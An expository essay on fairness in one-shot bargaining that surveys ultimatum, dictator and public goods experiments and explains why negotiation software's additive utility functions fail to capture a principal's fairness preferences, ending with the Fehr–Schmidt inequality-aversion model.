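# Fairness in one-shot bargaining, and why it is hard to write into an agent that negotiates for you

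## The games, the self-interested prediction and the delegate's task

In one-shot bargaining, people deal with each other once and never again. Economists and psychologists study it with small games played for real money. A player's choice in these games cannot earn her a reputation or bring a reprisal later, so any concern she shows for the other player's share needs another explanation. Many people do show such concern when they turn down money because the split seems unfair or share money they could keep. Researchers call the motives behind these choices social preferences, meaning preferences that depend on what others get, or on how and why they get it, as well as on one's own payoff.

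People sometimes bargain through a delegate, such as a lawyer, a broker or a program. The person the delegate represents is called the principal. A human delegate can guess that her principal would rather walk out than take an insulting offer, but a program has only what its designer wrote into it. Designers of negotiation software have usually written a formula based on the terms of the deal.

### The games

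In the ultimatum game, the experimenter provides a sum, say 100, and a proposer offers a responder part of it. If the responder accepts, they split the sum as proposed, and if she rejects, both get nothing. She cannot make a counter-offer, and both players know the rules from the start. The smallest offer a responder will accept is her acceptance threshold.

The dictator game takes away the responder's veto. One player divides the 100, and the other receives whatever the first player leaves.

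Three more games turn up in research on the same motives:

- Prisoner's dilemma: two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate.
- Trust game: the first player sends some of her money to the second, and the experimenter multiplies it on the way, usually by three. The second player then decides how much to send back.
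- Public goods game: each member of a group decides how much of her money to put into a common pool, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among all. A contribution raises the group's total but returns less to the contributor than it cost her.

### What players who care only for their own money would do

Game theorists solve the ultimatum game by backward induction: they work out the last decision first, then what an earlier player would do if she foresaw it. Suppose the smallest unit is 1. The responder decides last, and if she cares only about her own money, she accepts any offer of 1 or more because rejecting it would leave her with nothing. She gets nothing either way from an offer of 0, so she may accept or reject it. The proposer offers 0 and keeps 100 if she expects the responder to accept 0, and otherwise offers 1 and keeps 99. The prediction is therefore that the responder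 accepts a split of 100–0 or 99–1.

The dictator game has a single decision, so the induction has one step. A dictator who gives away x keeps 100 − x, which is largest when x is 0.

The same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose the responder announces beforehand that she will reject anything below 40. If the proposer believes her, the best offer is 40, and neither player could gain by changing only her own plan, which makes the pair of plans a Nash equilibrium. But if the proposer offers 10 anyway, rejecting it would cost the responder 10 and gain her nothing, so a responder who wants only money accepts. A proposer who foresees this ignores the threat. The threat works only if the responder can bind herself to it in advance or wants something besides money.

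### Why experimenters want one-shot, anonymous play

A game is one-shot when a player meets each partner only once, so how she plays cannot help or hurt her later. It is anonymous when neither player learns who the other is. In a stricter form of anonymity, the experimenter also cannot tell who made which choice.

Both conditions are meant to rule out ordinary self-interest. If the same two people play repeatedly, a responder who refuses 10 loses 10, but if her refusal leads the proposer to offer 40 instead of 10 in the next round, she gains 30 and ends up 20 ahead. Self-interest would then be enough to explain her refusal, and an observer could learn nothing from it about fairness. Playing once removes this motive within the game, and anonymity keeps players from facing gossip, revenge or gratitude outside the laboratory. Neither condition can remove habits that people formed in dealing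 with neighbours and colleagues whom they do meet again, which leaves room for dispute about what the results mean.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function gives each possible result a number, with higher numbers for results the person prefers. Those preferences can be about anything, although the word "utility" suggests money or pleasure. If a player cares only about her own money, her utility depends only on her own payoff, but if she prefers a 50–50 split to a 60–40 split in her own favour, it also depends on something else, such as how equal the split is. Saying that someone maximises utility is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that she is selfish.

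Expected utility extends the idea to uncertain results. For each option, a decision-maker multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products, then chooses the option with the highest sum. Suppose a proposer cares only about money and counts each unit as one unit of utility. To use invented numbers, she thinks responders accept an offer of 40 with probability 0.95 and an offer of 20 with probability 0.6. Offering 40 is worth 60 × 0.95 = 57 to her and offering 20 is worth 80 × 0.6 = 48, so she offers 40.

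A generous offer in the ultimatum game does not show that the proposer is generous, since she may simply fear that the responder will reject a low one. The prediction of a 99–1 split assumes that the proposer wants only money and expects the same of the responder. A rejection is better evidence that a player cares about more than money, because a responder who turns down 20 gives up a certain gain. In the dictator game nobody can reject, so fear of rejection cannot explain a gift.

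### How negotiation software represents its principal

Negotiation programs use the same apparatus. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, set out a version that the field still builds on, adapting a scoring system from the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa. A deal x consists of values for several issues, such as price, date and quality. The program scores each issue separately between 0 and 1, multiplies each score by a weight for that issue's importance, and adds the results:

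V(x) = w₁V₁(x₁) + w₂V₂(x₂) + … + wₙVₙ(xₙ), where the weights sum to 1.

This additive form remains the norm in the annual Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which began in 2010. According to *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026), the competition's shared platform gives each party one private function of this kind.

The second part is a reservation value, which Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, define as the utility an agent receives when it makes no agreement. A program rejects any deal worth less. The reservation value also affects how boldly the program should bid. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, give the example of two friends, Bo and Ace, choosing a restaurant. Bo has time for one proposal. Fast food is worth 0.3 to Bo, Italian 0.5 and sushi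 0.9, and the chances that Ace agrees are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Without a fallback, Bo should propose fast food, which has an expected utility of 0.27, against 0.20 for Italian and 0.18 for sushi. If Bo has a meal worth 0.2 in the freezer, sushi becomes the best proposal. Its expected utility is now 0.34 (0.9 × 0.2 from Ace agreeing plus 0.2 × 0.8 from Ace refusing), against 0.32 for Italian and 0.29 for fast food.

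The third part is a rule for conceding. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, give a simple form of it for a broker who buys haulage and wants to pay little:

offer(t) = minimum + t^(1/β) × (target − minimum).

Here t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, and β sets the shape of the curve. If the minimum is $1,800 and the target is $2,000, then halfway to the deadline a broker offers about $1,835 with β = 0.4, $1,900 with β = 1, and about $1,959 with β = 3. The program accepts the carrier's price once that price is at least as good as its own next offer. The formula sets every price, and the language model, if there is one, only puts the offers into words.

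### Two deals with the same score

Suppose a program is buying a desk for its principal. It negotiates the price, between 100 and 200, and the delivery time, between 0 and 10 days. The price score falls evenly from 1 at 100 to 0 at 200, and the delivery score from 1 at 0 days to 0 at 10 days. Price has a weight of 0.6 and delivery 0.4. The seller pays 100 for the desk, plus 2 for each day it delivers before day 10.

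| Deal | Buyer's score | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Price 160, delivery in 2 days | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 160 − 116 = 44 |
| Price 120, delivery in 8 days | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 | 120 − 104 = 16 |

The seller earns almost three times as much from the first deal as from the second, but the buyer's program ranks them equal. If the seller had paid 60 for the desk, the profit on the first deal would rise to 84, and the deal's score would still be 0.56. A human buyer who found this out might feel cheated and leave. The change doesn't affect V because its only inputs are the price and the delivery time. Replacing the weighted sum with a more complex function of the same two inputs would leave the same gap.

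These programs do take the other side into account elsewhere, but only as a means to the principal's score. Florijn and colleagues' method needs an estimate of how likely the opponent is to accept each bid. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002), in *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*, describe a program that searches among deals of equal value to itself for the one the opponent will probably like best, since that deal is the most likely to be accepted. Some concession rules resemble reciprocity, which means accepting a loss to reward kind conduct or punish unkind conduct. The strategy MiCRO, which Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extend to several parties, makes a new offer only when its opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has. But it counts the opponent's offers without estimating what they are worth to the opponent, and its purpose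 is to avoid conceding without getting anything in return. The competition's organisers can also measure the fairness of finished deals, for instance by their distance from the deal that maximises the product of both sides' gains, but the competing agents' utility functions do not include fairness.

### The same program in the ultimatum game

When this program plays responder for a share of 100, the share is the only issue, so its weight is 1. The program gets nothing if there is no deal, so its reservation value is 0. The concession rule has no effect because an ultimatum has only one turn, which is also the last. On the last turn, the rule-based agent that de Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested takes any offer above its floor, so the program accepts an offer of 1. As dictator, it keeps all 100. Both choices match what backward induction predicts for a person who cares only about money.

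If the principal would refuse anything below 30, the designer can make the program refuse it too by entering 30 as the reservation value. *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (2020) defines the reservation value this way, as the minimum utility an offer must have to be acceptable. For a self-interested player, that minimum equals the value of having no deal. For a responder who turns down 20 when the alternative is nothing, the two differ, and a program that uses one number for both will misjudge which offer to make when it is the proposer. If the program credits the proposer from before with 30 whenever the deal fails, and keeps the same guesses about acceptance, offering 40 is now worth 57 + 0.05 × 30 = 58.5 and offering 20 is worth 48 + 0.4 × 30 = 60. The program therefore offers 20, which is the kind of low offer the reservation value was meant to protect the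 principal from.

A careful designer would keep the two numbers separate, but a threshold of 30 still applies only when the program is the responder. It would not lead a program playing the dictator to share anything, and it does not show why the threshold should be 30 or whether it should change with the circumstances.

Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, attribute part of the trouble to research on negotiating agents concentrating on how an agent should act on preferences, while the preferences themselves are "often considered externally given". They cite work by the psychologist Jared Curhan and others which found that people's willingness to accept a deal depends not only on its terms but also on whether they lost face, whether the other side listened, and whether the talks laid a good foundation for a later relationship.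 In a one-shot game with a stranger, the later relationship should not matter, but losing face and being heard still can. People also often judge their own result against what they think the other party received, a comparison that V leaves out. And they disagree about what fairness requires, with some favouring equal shares and others shares in proportion to effort or need.

Baarslag and colleagues nonetheless think conventional methods can handle much of this. One way is to include psychological factors in the utility function, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt showed can be done without breaking the basic rules of utility theory. The designer still has to decide which factors to include, in what form and with what weights, so that the program bargains as its principal would.

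## What people offer and reject when reputation cannot pay

Few people would accept an offer of 1 out of 100 in an ultimatum game, and most give something away in a dictator game. A program that maximises its principal's money would accept the 1 and, as dictator, keep everything. Economists have been measuring this difference since 1982, but they disagree about its cause, because a player who seems to be giving up money for fairness may only be protecting her reputation.

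### Offers and rejections

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, give Güth's reasons for it. People in earlier bargaining experiments usually talked face to face, so their looks or whether they already knew each other could sway the result, and Güth wanted to remove as much of that influence as he could. He also knew of experiments in which people had often divided a reward fairly, and he wondered whether they would still do so in the simplest game that left any room for strategy.

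The 21 proposers had between 4 and 10 German marks to divide. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, put their average offer at 36.7% and mention a responder who turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. The players came back a week later, after they had time to think about the game. According to Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer then fell to 32%, the number of equal splits dropped from seven to two, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. Proposers had moved slightly towards the self-interested solution, but responders were not ready to accept it.

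Twenty-one pairs are too few to support firm conclusions. Oosterbeek and colleagues combined 75 results from 37 papers, covering 25 countries. They left out experiments that used imaginary money or had groups make the decisions. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the sum and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. As in the first experiment, proposers who were new to the game offered more, but the rejection rate did not depend on experience.

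These averages don't show how much acceptance depends on the size of the offer. In Güth and Kocher's survey, the most common offer is half the money, and responders almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%. They accept smaller offers less often, and below 20% the acceptance rate quickly approaches zero. A proposer who cares only about money therefore does best to offer between 40% and 50%.

Rejections are evidence against self-interest, and they also rule out a concern for the players' combined earnings, which could explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A responder who refuses 20 out of 100 destroys the whole 100. As Güth and Kocher argue, carelessness cannot explain how often responders reject offers that are unfair but still worth having. Careless players might reject low offers a little more often than high ones, because a mistake costs less when the offer is small.

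The way an experimenter asks for the decision also affects it. In most experiments the responder sees an offer and then answers. In others she first states the smallest offer she would accept, and the experimenter applies her answer to whatever offer arrives. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher in studies that used this second procedure, though other differences between the studies may have contributed. A principal who tells a program in advance what to refuse is in much the same position as these responders, and she may set a higher threshold than she would keep to if she saw the actual offer.

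### Generosity without the threat of rejection

Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, compared ultimatum games with dictator games, where the other player cannot reject the offer, to find out how much of a typical offer is generosity. If proposers offered money only to be fair, they would offer as much in both games. They offered significantly less in dictator games, and the researchers concluded that fairness "by itself" could not explain what ultimatum proposers do.

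*Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) reports that when dictators had $10 to divide, 79% still left the other player something and 20% left half, with $3 the most common gift. *Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2006) puts the average gift in the same study at 24%. Ultimatum proposers usually offer 40%, which suggests that they would still give somewhat more than half of their typical offer if the other player had no veto. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different groups of players.

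Forsythe and colleagues also had some groups play for imaginary money. The results of both the ultimatum and dictator games replicated when players were paid, but the ultimatum results did not replicate without pay. Surveys that ask people how they would divide a hypothetical sum are therefore weak evidence of how they would divide a real one.

Dictator games have since become a standard tool, and *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of 616 experimental treatments. On average, dictators gave away 28.3% of the money, but few gave close to that amount. About 36% of them gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything. Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann reanalysed the data in 2014 and found the results robust with one exception. Unlike Engel, they found that giving falls when the dictator may also take money from the recipient.

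Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick tested the role of the veto in another way in 1995. The first player chose between an equal split of $4 and a split in her own favour, which ranged from $2.20–$1.80 to $3.80–$0.20. One version was an ordinary ultimatum game. In the "impunity" version, the second player could refuse an unequal split but lost only her own share. Over the last five of ten rounds, the first player chose the unequal split and the second accepted it in 30% of the ultimatum games and all of the impunity games.

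This seems to show that people share only under threat, but dictators share even when there is no threat. Bolton and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a further experiment, in which dictators seemed to decide how much to give out of all the money available in a session rather than game by game. An impunity player who took the larger share in all ten games would still have left the others $10 of the $40, or 25%, which is close to what dictators give. She may have felt that this was generous enough.

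### Larger stakes

Most of these games are played for small sums. The median in Oosterbeek and colleagues' collection was $10, so rejecting an offer of a fifth costs $2, and people might pay that much to annoy a stranger who has tried to cheat them.

Larger stakes do not change offers very much. Relative to national income per head, the largest sum in the collection was several thousand times the smallest, yet the estimated difference in the share that proposers offer is less than six percentage points. Responders react more to the stakes and reject fewer offers when more money is involved, but they care more about the share than the amount. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that, around the average stake, enlarging the sum by 48% reduces rejections as much as raising the offer by one percentage point. For example, if a proposer offers 40 out of 100, increasing the sum to 148 at the same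 share gives the responder 19.2 more, while raising the offer to 41 out of 100 gives her 1 more, but both changes make her more likely to accept by about the same amount.

It is hard to study whether people reject very low offers when the stakes are much larger, because proposers seldom make such offers. In an experiment in north-east India, published in 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues addressed this by telling proposers in the instructions that a responder who wanted to earn as much as possible should accept any positive offer. Many proposers then offered little. The sums ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and the largest was worth about 40 weeks' wages. As the stakes rose, the rejection rate approached zero.

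Responders became more willing to accept low offers as the stakes rose. The instructions might have made low offers seem more acceptable in general, but they do not easily explain the effect of the stakes. A more natural explanation is that people will give up only a limited amount of money for fairness. A responder who would give up at most 50 to punish an unfair proposer will refuse 20 out of 100 but accept 200 out of 1,000, although each offer is a fifth of the total. A program that refused every offer below 30% on her behalf, whatever the total, would turn down the 200 she would have accepted.

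### Other societies

Most players in the early experiments were students in rich countries. In 1991, Alvin Roth and colleagues compared players in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. Players behaved alike in all four cities in a market game, but in the ultimatum game offers were higher in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana than in Tokyo, and lowest in Jerusalem. Roth and colleagues ruled out language, currency and experimenter as causes because these had made no difference in the market game, and thought culture might be responsible.

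Comparing single cities cannot establish that, however, because two American cities might differ as much as an American and a Japanese one. Nancy Buchan and colleagues compared students in Pennsylvania and Tokyo and found higher offers in Tokyo, the reverse of the earlier result. Oosterbeek and colleagues therefore grouped their results into eight regions, and found no significant differences in what proposers offered. But responders in Asia rejected more offers than Americans did, and responders in the eastern United States rejected more than those in the west. Differences in income, inequality and trust between countries did not explain either side's behaviour. Of the cultural measures they tried, only respect for authority made a difference, with lower offers in countries where people respect it more.

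Anthropologists have found much greater variation outside industrial societies. Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who offered 26% on average. He and his colleagues then ran games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and published the first results in 2001. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 26% to 58%. In some of the societies, responders almost always accepted low offers. In others, including the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders refused even offers of more than half. The researchers connected these refusals with local customs of gift-giving, in which accepting a large gift creates an obligation to the giver.

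In all 15 societies, people departed from the self-interested prediction. Offers were higher where people relied more on markets in daily life and where they gained more from working with others outside the family. This is evidence against the idea that buying and selling make people selfish, though the researchers could not determine the direction of causation from only 15 societies. Because behaviour varied so much between societies, no single acceptance threshold would suit every principal. An agent with a 30% floor would refuse offers that a Machiguenga responder's neighbours readily accept, and would accept gifts that an Au responder might prefer to decline.

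### Cooperation that depends on what others do

In the public goods game, players can benefit others, and no one can veto the outcome. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr devised a version in 2001 that shows how each player's contribution depends on what the others contribute. Players formed groups of four, and each received 20 tokens. Every token in the common pool paid 0.4 to each member, so a player who contributed one token lost 0.6, while the group gained 0.6.

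Each player first chose a contribution. She then filled in a table showing what she would contribute if the others gave 0 on average, if they gave 1, and so on up to 20. The experimenters drew one player in each group at random and set her contribution by looking up the average of the other three players' first choices in her table. Any entry could therefore cost her money. The players knew they would play only once, so a self-interested player should have written 0 in every row.

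About 30% of the 44 students did so. Half of the students gave more when the others gave more, though most fell somewhat short of matching them. Economists call these people conditional cooperators. Their behaviour is a form of reciprocity, except that they respond to what others might do rather than to what they have done. Another 14% gave more as the others' contributions rose to a certain point, then gave less as those contributions rose further.

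Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues cast some doubt on this interpretation in 2016. They made sure players knew they were playing with computers, which cannot benefit from anyone's kindness. The players still filled in their tables much as people do when playing with other people. Some conditional cooperators may therefore misunderstand the game and think that matching the others will earn them more. This objection is weaker against rejections in the ultimatum game, where the responder only chooses between some money and none.

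### Play that nobody can observe

Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, suspected that dictators in ordinary anonymous games were thinking about the experimenter, who could still see what each of them did. A dictator who keeps everything might worry that the experimenter will not invite her back, or will put her in a less profitable experiment next time. She might also dislike looking greedy.

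They designed a "double-blind" procedure to remove these worries. Fourteen dictators each took an opaque envelope to the back of the room and opened it inside a cardboard box. Twelve envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two held twenty blank slips. Each dictator kept any ten of the bills and slips and left the other ten in the envelope, so that all the envelopes felt equally thick. A student monitor, rather than the experimenter, then took them to the recipients in another room. A recipient who found no money could not be sure that anyone had been mean to her, since her envelope might have held none to begin with.

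In three such sessions, 36 dictators had money to give. Two-thirds of them gave nothing, 84% gave at most one dollar, and two gave half. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that concern for others in these games comes mainly from what people expect others to think or do, not from a private taste for equality.

Bolton and colleagues tested directly whether being observed by the experimenter changed what dictators gave, and found no effect. They suggested that differences in the written instructions explained the gap between the earlier studies. In Bolton and Zwick's ultimatum experiment, the proportion of games in which the first player chose the larger share and the second accepted rose from 30% to 46% when the experimenter could not tell who had done what. Privacy may have had some effect, but most games still did not end in the outcome expected of self-interested players.

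Even in a double-blind game, the recipient knows that somebody could have given her more, and a dictator may not want her to think he is mean, though she will never learn his name. Koch and Normann therefore chose recipients at random from British telephone directories and posted the money to them. Half of the recipients also got an explanation of the experiment. The others got only an envelope with whatever coins the dictator had given them, and didn't know they were taking part in an experiment.

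| Dictator game | Who could learn what | Dictators who gave nothing | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forsythe and colleagues | Experimenter could link gifts to dictators | 30% | 24% |
| Hoffman and colleagues, double-blind | Recipient knew the game, nobody knew who gave what | 64% | 9.2% |
| Koch and Normann, recipients informed | Same | 58% | 10.3% |
| Koch and Normann, recipients not informed | Recipient did not know there was a game | 64% | 9.4% |

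Keeping recipients uninformed made almost no difference. More than a third of the dictators still gave something, and 3 of the 36 gave 40% or 50% of their money to a stranger who had no way of knowing whether this was generous. With so few players, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten or even twenty percentage points. But it is hard to see what reputation these givers could have been protecting, except in their own eyes. Koch and Normann acknowledge this possibility. Their dictators may have cared about the recipient, but they may also have enjoyed giving, wanted to think well of themselves or wanted to avoid guilt.

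Generosity shrinks a good deal when nobody is watching, either because of the privacy or because of the instructions that came with it. Rejections seem to depend less on an audience. In *The Nature of Human Altruism* (2003), Fehr and Fischbacher reported their experiment in which responders played ten ultimatum games against ten different proposers under each of two conditions. In one, responders had a reputation to protect, because each new proposer could see what they had accepted and rejected before. In the other, proposers knew nothing about the responder's past.

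Slightly more than 80% of the 72 responders set higher thresholds when later proposers could see their record, so they evidently understood that a reputation for toughness is worth money. Yet they also refused low offers when no later proposer could find out, even though refusing cost them just as much and gained them nothing. If they had failed to notice that their record was hidden, their thresholds would have been about the same in both conditions.

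In 2009, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues tested whether responders would refuse money even when refusing did the proposer no harm. In the standard game, 60% to 70% of responders rejected unfair offers. In an impunity game, where only the responder loses money by refusing, 30% to 40% still did. The proportion was about the same when the proposer also never learned that the responder could refuse.

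In the private game, rejecting an offer can't teach the proposer a lesson or even let him know that the responder is angry. It also makes the two players' payoffs more unequal, which is hard to explain if people reject offers because they dislike inequality. Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that emotions such as anger commit people to a course of action regardless of its immediate consequences. Over a lifetime, someone who reliably gets angry at unfair treatment may gain a reputation that protects her, even though her anger gains her nothing in this game.

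Their result does not fit easily with Bolton and Zwick's impunity game, in which every responder in the last five rounds accepted the smaller share. Those players had ten rounds to learn that refusing achieved nothing, and perhaps they had stopped refusing for that reason. The proportion of people who refuse money in private is therefore uncertain. Yamagishi's comparison does indicate that many rejections depend on the power to hurt the proposer, since rejections fell by about half when responders lost that power.

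### Strong reciprocity

Some economists and anthropologists take these results as evidence that many people are disposed to cooperate with those who cooperate and punish those who don't, even when this leaves them worse off and they expect nothing in return. In 2000, Herbert Gintis proposed an evolutionary model of this disposition, which he called strong reciprocity.

Its defenders point especially to punishment by people who have not been harmed. In experiments that Fehr and Fischbacher published in 2004, a third player watched a dictator game and could pay to reduce the dictator's earnings. Most third players did so when the dictator gave less than half. In a similar experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, 46% of observers paid to punish a player who had defected while her partner cooperated, and 21% did so when both had defected. An observer who punishes someone she will not meet again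 cannot expect better treatment from that person.

In 2003, Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and colleagues used a model of competition between groups to explain how people could have evolved a disposition to punish others even when it leaves them worse off. A group with enough punishers keeps its members cooperating and does better than other groups. Once nearly everyone cooperates, punishers lose little because there is hardly anyone left to punish. The disposition might therefore survive once it had become common, though it would die out in a population of selfish people.

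The philosopher Francesco Guala objected in 2012 that people seldom punish in this way outside the laboratory. Defenders replied that effective punishment should be rare, because the threat alone keeps people in line. Critics pointed out that if both frequent and rare punishment would confirm the theory, field observations can no longer test it. The Turkana, who herd livestock in East Africa, provide one of the clearer cases. The community discusses whether a man behaved like a coward in battle, and men of his own age group beat him if they decide that he did. Some of these men were not endangered by his cowardice, but all of them must go on living with him and with each other, so they have reputations to consider.

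The behaviours grouped under strong reciprocity may not occur in the same people. In 2012 Yamagishi and colleagues compared how the same people played several games, and found that those who rejected unfair offers were no more cooperative than others in the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma. If a single motive caused both cooperation and punishment, the same people should show both. A principal who refuses low offers may therefore have no interest in making generous ones, and a designer should not infer one from the other.

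### Habits from repeated life

The rival explanation starts from the fact that people can rarely be sure they will never meet someone again. In 2011, Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby used computer simulations to study the effects of this uncertainty. Their agents met in pairs and received an imperfect clue about whether they would meet again. Each agent then decided whether to cooperate, and those that earned more left more descendants.

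An agent that cooperates with someone it never meets again loses a little, once, while an agent that exploits a future partner loses all the benefits of a long relationship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooperating means giving up 3 points and a lasting partnership is worth 20. If the chance of meeting again is only 20%, cooperating has an expected value of 0.2 × 20 − 3 = 1 point, so it is worthwhile even though the two will usually not meet again. In the simulations, agents evolved to cooperate even when they had good evidence that an encounter was one-shot. Generosity towards strangers could therefore evolve from ordinary exchange of favours, without competition between groups.

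Defenders of strong reciprocity have questioned whether people are as confused as this seems to imply. Fehr and Henrich argued in 2003 that early humans also dealt with people they were unlikely to see again, so they should have evolved the ability to tell brief encounters from lasting ones. Fehr and Fischbacher's responders could tell them apart. But Delton and colleagues' argument doesn't require that people be unable to tell the difference. People can keep an evolved tendency even when they know it won't benefit them this time, and the tendency can still grow stronger when they know it will. Both sides would therefore expect responders to set higher thresholds when their record is visible.

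Researchers have also criticised the simulations. Matthew Zefferman showed in 2014 that one-shot cooperation does not reliably evolve if agents have strategies available besides tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Jonas Zimmermann and Charles Efferson found in 2017 that it also does not reliably evolve if agents can change their behaviour as they learn more about how long a relationship will last. Delton's explanation describes what could have happened under certain conditions, but it is unclear whether those conditions held.

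David Rand and colleagues proposed a version in which people acquire the habit during their own lives. According to their social heuristics hypothesis, people learn that cooperating usually benefits them in daily life, where they deal with the same partners repeatedly, so cooperation becomes their first impulse. In a one-shot game, someone who stops to think may realise that cooperating won't benefit them and overrule the impulse. The hypothesis therefore predicts that people will cooperate more when they have to decide quickly.

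David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in 2012 that players told to decide within ten seconds in a one-shot public goods game contributed more than players told to wait. Twenty-one laboratories then repeated one of their experiments, following a plan published in advance, and reported the results together in 2017. Across all players, those told to hurry contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those told to wait. In the original data, they had contributed 8.6 points more.

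The replication also showed how the original effect might have arisen. About 66% of the players told to hurry took longer than ten seconds. When the analysts excluded everyone who had missed the time limit, as in the original study, the hurried players appeared to contribute 10 points more. But this removed two-thirds of one group and few of the other, so the groups were no longer comparable. People who decide quickly may be more cooperative to begin with, or may have understood the game differently.

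Rand's side could reply that a time limit most players ignore is a poor test of what happens under time pressure. In his 2016 meta-analysis of 67 studies, people who relied on intuition cooperated more in one-shot games. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues analyzed 82 experiments with about 29,000 participants. They found a smaller effect, and could not detect any once they excluded six experiments that had encouraged people to follow their emotions. Participants in those six may well have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see.

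These failures count against the claim that cooperation is people's quick response and selfishness their considered one. People may still bring habits from repeated dealings into one-shot games, and the evidence for that is better. In 2016, Alexander Peysakhovich and Rand had people play prisoner's dilemmas under conditions that made lasting cooperation either profitable or unprofitable. Everyone then played the same one-shot games. Those who came from the cooperative setting gave more, trusted more and were more willing to punish selfishness. Experiments with children have mixed results but fit the same account. Güth and Kocher conclude that, on the whole, children make higher offers and reach agreement more often as they grow up.

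Both sides agree on what the responders did. Someone may crave sugar because her ancestors often went hungry, but she does not eat cake to prepare for a famine. Similarly, a responder may have learned to refuse unfair offers because refusing benefits her among neighbours, or inherited the tendency from ancestors who benefited from it, and still refuse a stranger's offer today with no thought of gain. The experiments with hidden records and private refusals support the view that responders have a motive other than gain, whatever its origin. They give much less support to the idea that this motive is concern for the other person, since it can lead a responder to give up her own money without helping or hurting anyone.

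The history of people's tendency to refuse low offers could still matter to a principal deciding what to ask of a delegate. She might be glad of a program that takes the money if she sees her refusals as a habit that misfires with strangers, but the same program would not do what she wants if she refuses because she thinks nobody should accept such treatment.

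## Utility functions that count other people's payoffs

Suppose the principal does want her program to refuse low offers and share money as she would. The simplest repair is to add the other side's payoff to the formula, with a weight a:

U = own payoff + a × other's payoff.

A positive a makes the program altruistic. If a is 0.3, it still keeps all 100 as dictator, because each unit it gives away lowers its utility by 1 and raises it by only 0.3. If a is above 1, it gives everything away. The textbook chapter *Distribution* points out that a rejection harms both players, so the program also never refuses an offer.

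A negative weight produces refusals. With a = −0.5, an offer of 20 is worth 20 − 0.5 × 80 = −20, which is less than the 0 from no deal. But a negative weight also lowers the program's utility whenever the other side gets more, so the program will never share anything. One formula can produce both refusals and sharing only if the weight changes with the circumstances, and in the best-known models it changes with who has more.

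### Disliking inequality in both directions

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed this utility function for a player i who faces one other player, j:

U_i = x_i − α_i · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i · max(x_i − x_j, 0).

Here x_i and x_j are the two players' money payoffs. The expression max(…, 0) equals the difference in brackets when positive and 0 otherwise, so at most one penalty applies. A player who is behind loses α for every unit of the gap, and a player who is ahead loses β. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for both players in a 60–40 split. The player with 40 has utility 40 − 1 × 20 = 20, and the player with 60 has utility 60 − 0.25 × 20 = 55.

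Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α. They base this on a 1989 experiment in which George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to rank pairs of payoffs for themselves and someone else. People strongly disliked getting less than the other person, and many also disliked getting more, though not as much.

Fehr and Schmidt also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1. Someone with a β of 0.5 who is ahead does not care whether she keeps one more dollar or gives it to the other player. With a β of 1, she would be willing to burn a dollar just to reduce her lead, which seems implausible. Some people enjoy being ahead and so have a negative β, but Fehr and Schmidt leave them out because they would hardly affect the results of these games. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if this reduces the other player's payoff by at least (1 + α)/α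 dollars, which is $2 if α is 1 and $1.25 if α is 4.

In larger groups, each player compares her payoff with every other player's, and the formula averages the penalties. She does not care about inequality among the others.

### From the formula to an offer

The acceptance threshold follows in a few steps. Let s be the share of the money that the proposer offers, and suppose it is less than half. If the responder accepts, she gets s and the proposer gets 1 − s, so she is behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) and rejecting is worth 0. She therefore accepts if

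s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which means s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

A responder with an α of 0.75 refuses any offer below 30 out of 100. The threshold rises with α but never reaches half. She always accepts half or more because β is below 1, so her dislike of being ahead never outweighs the money.

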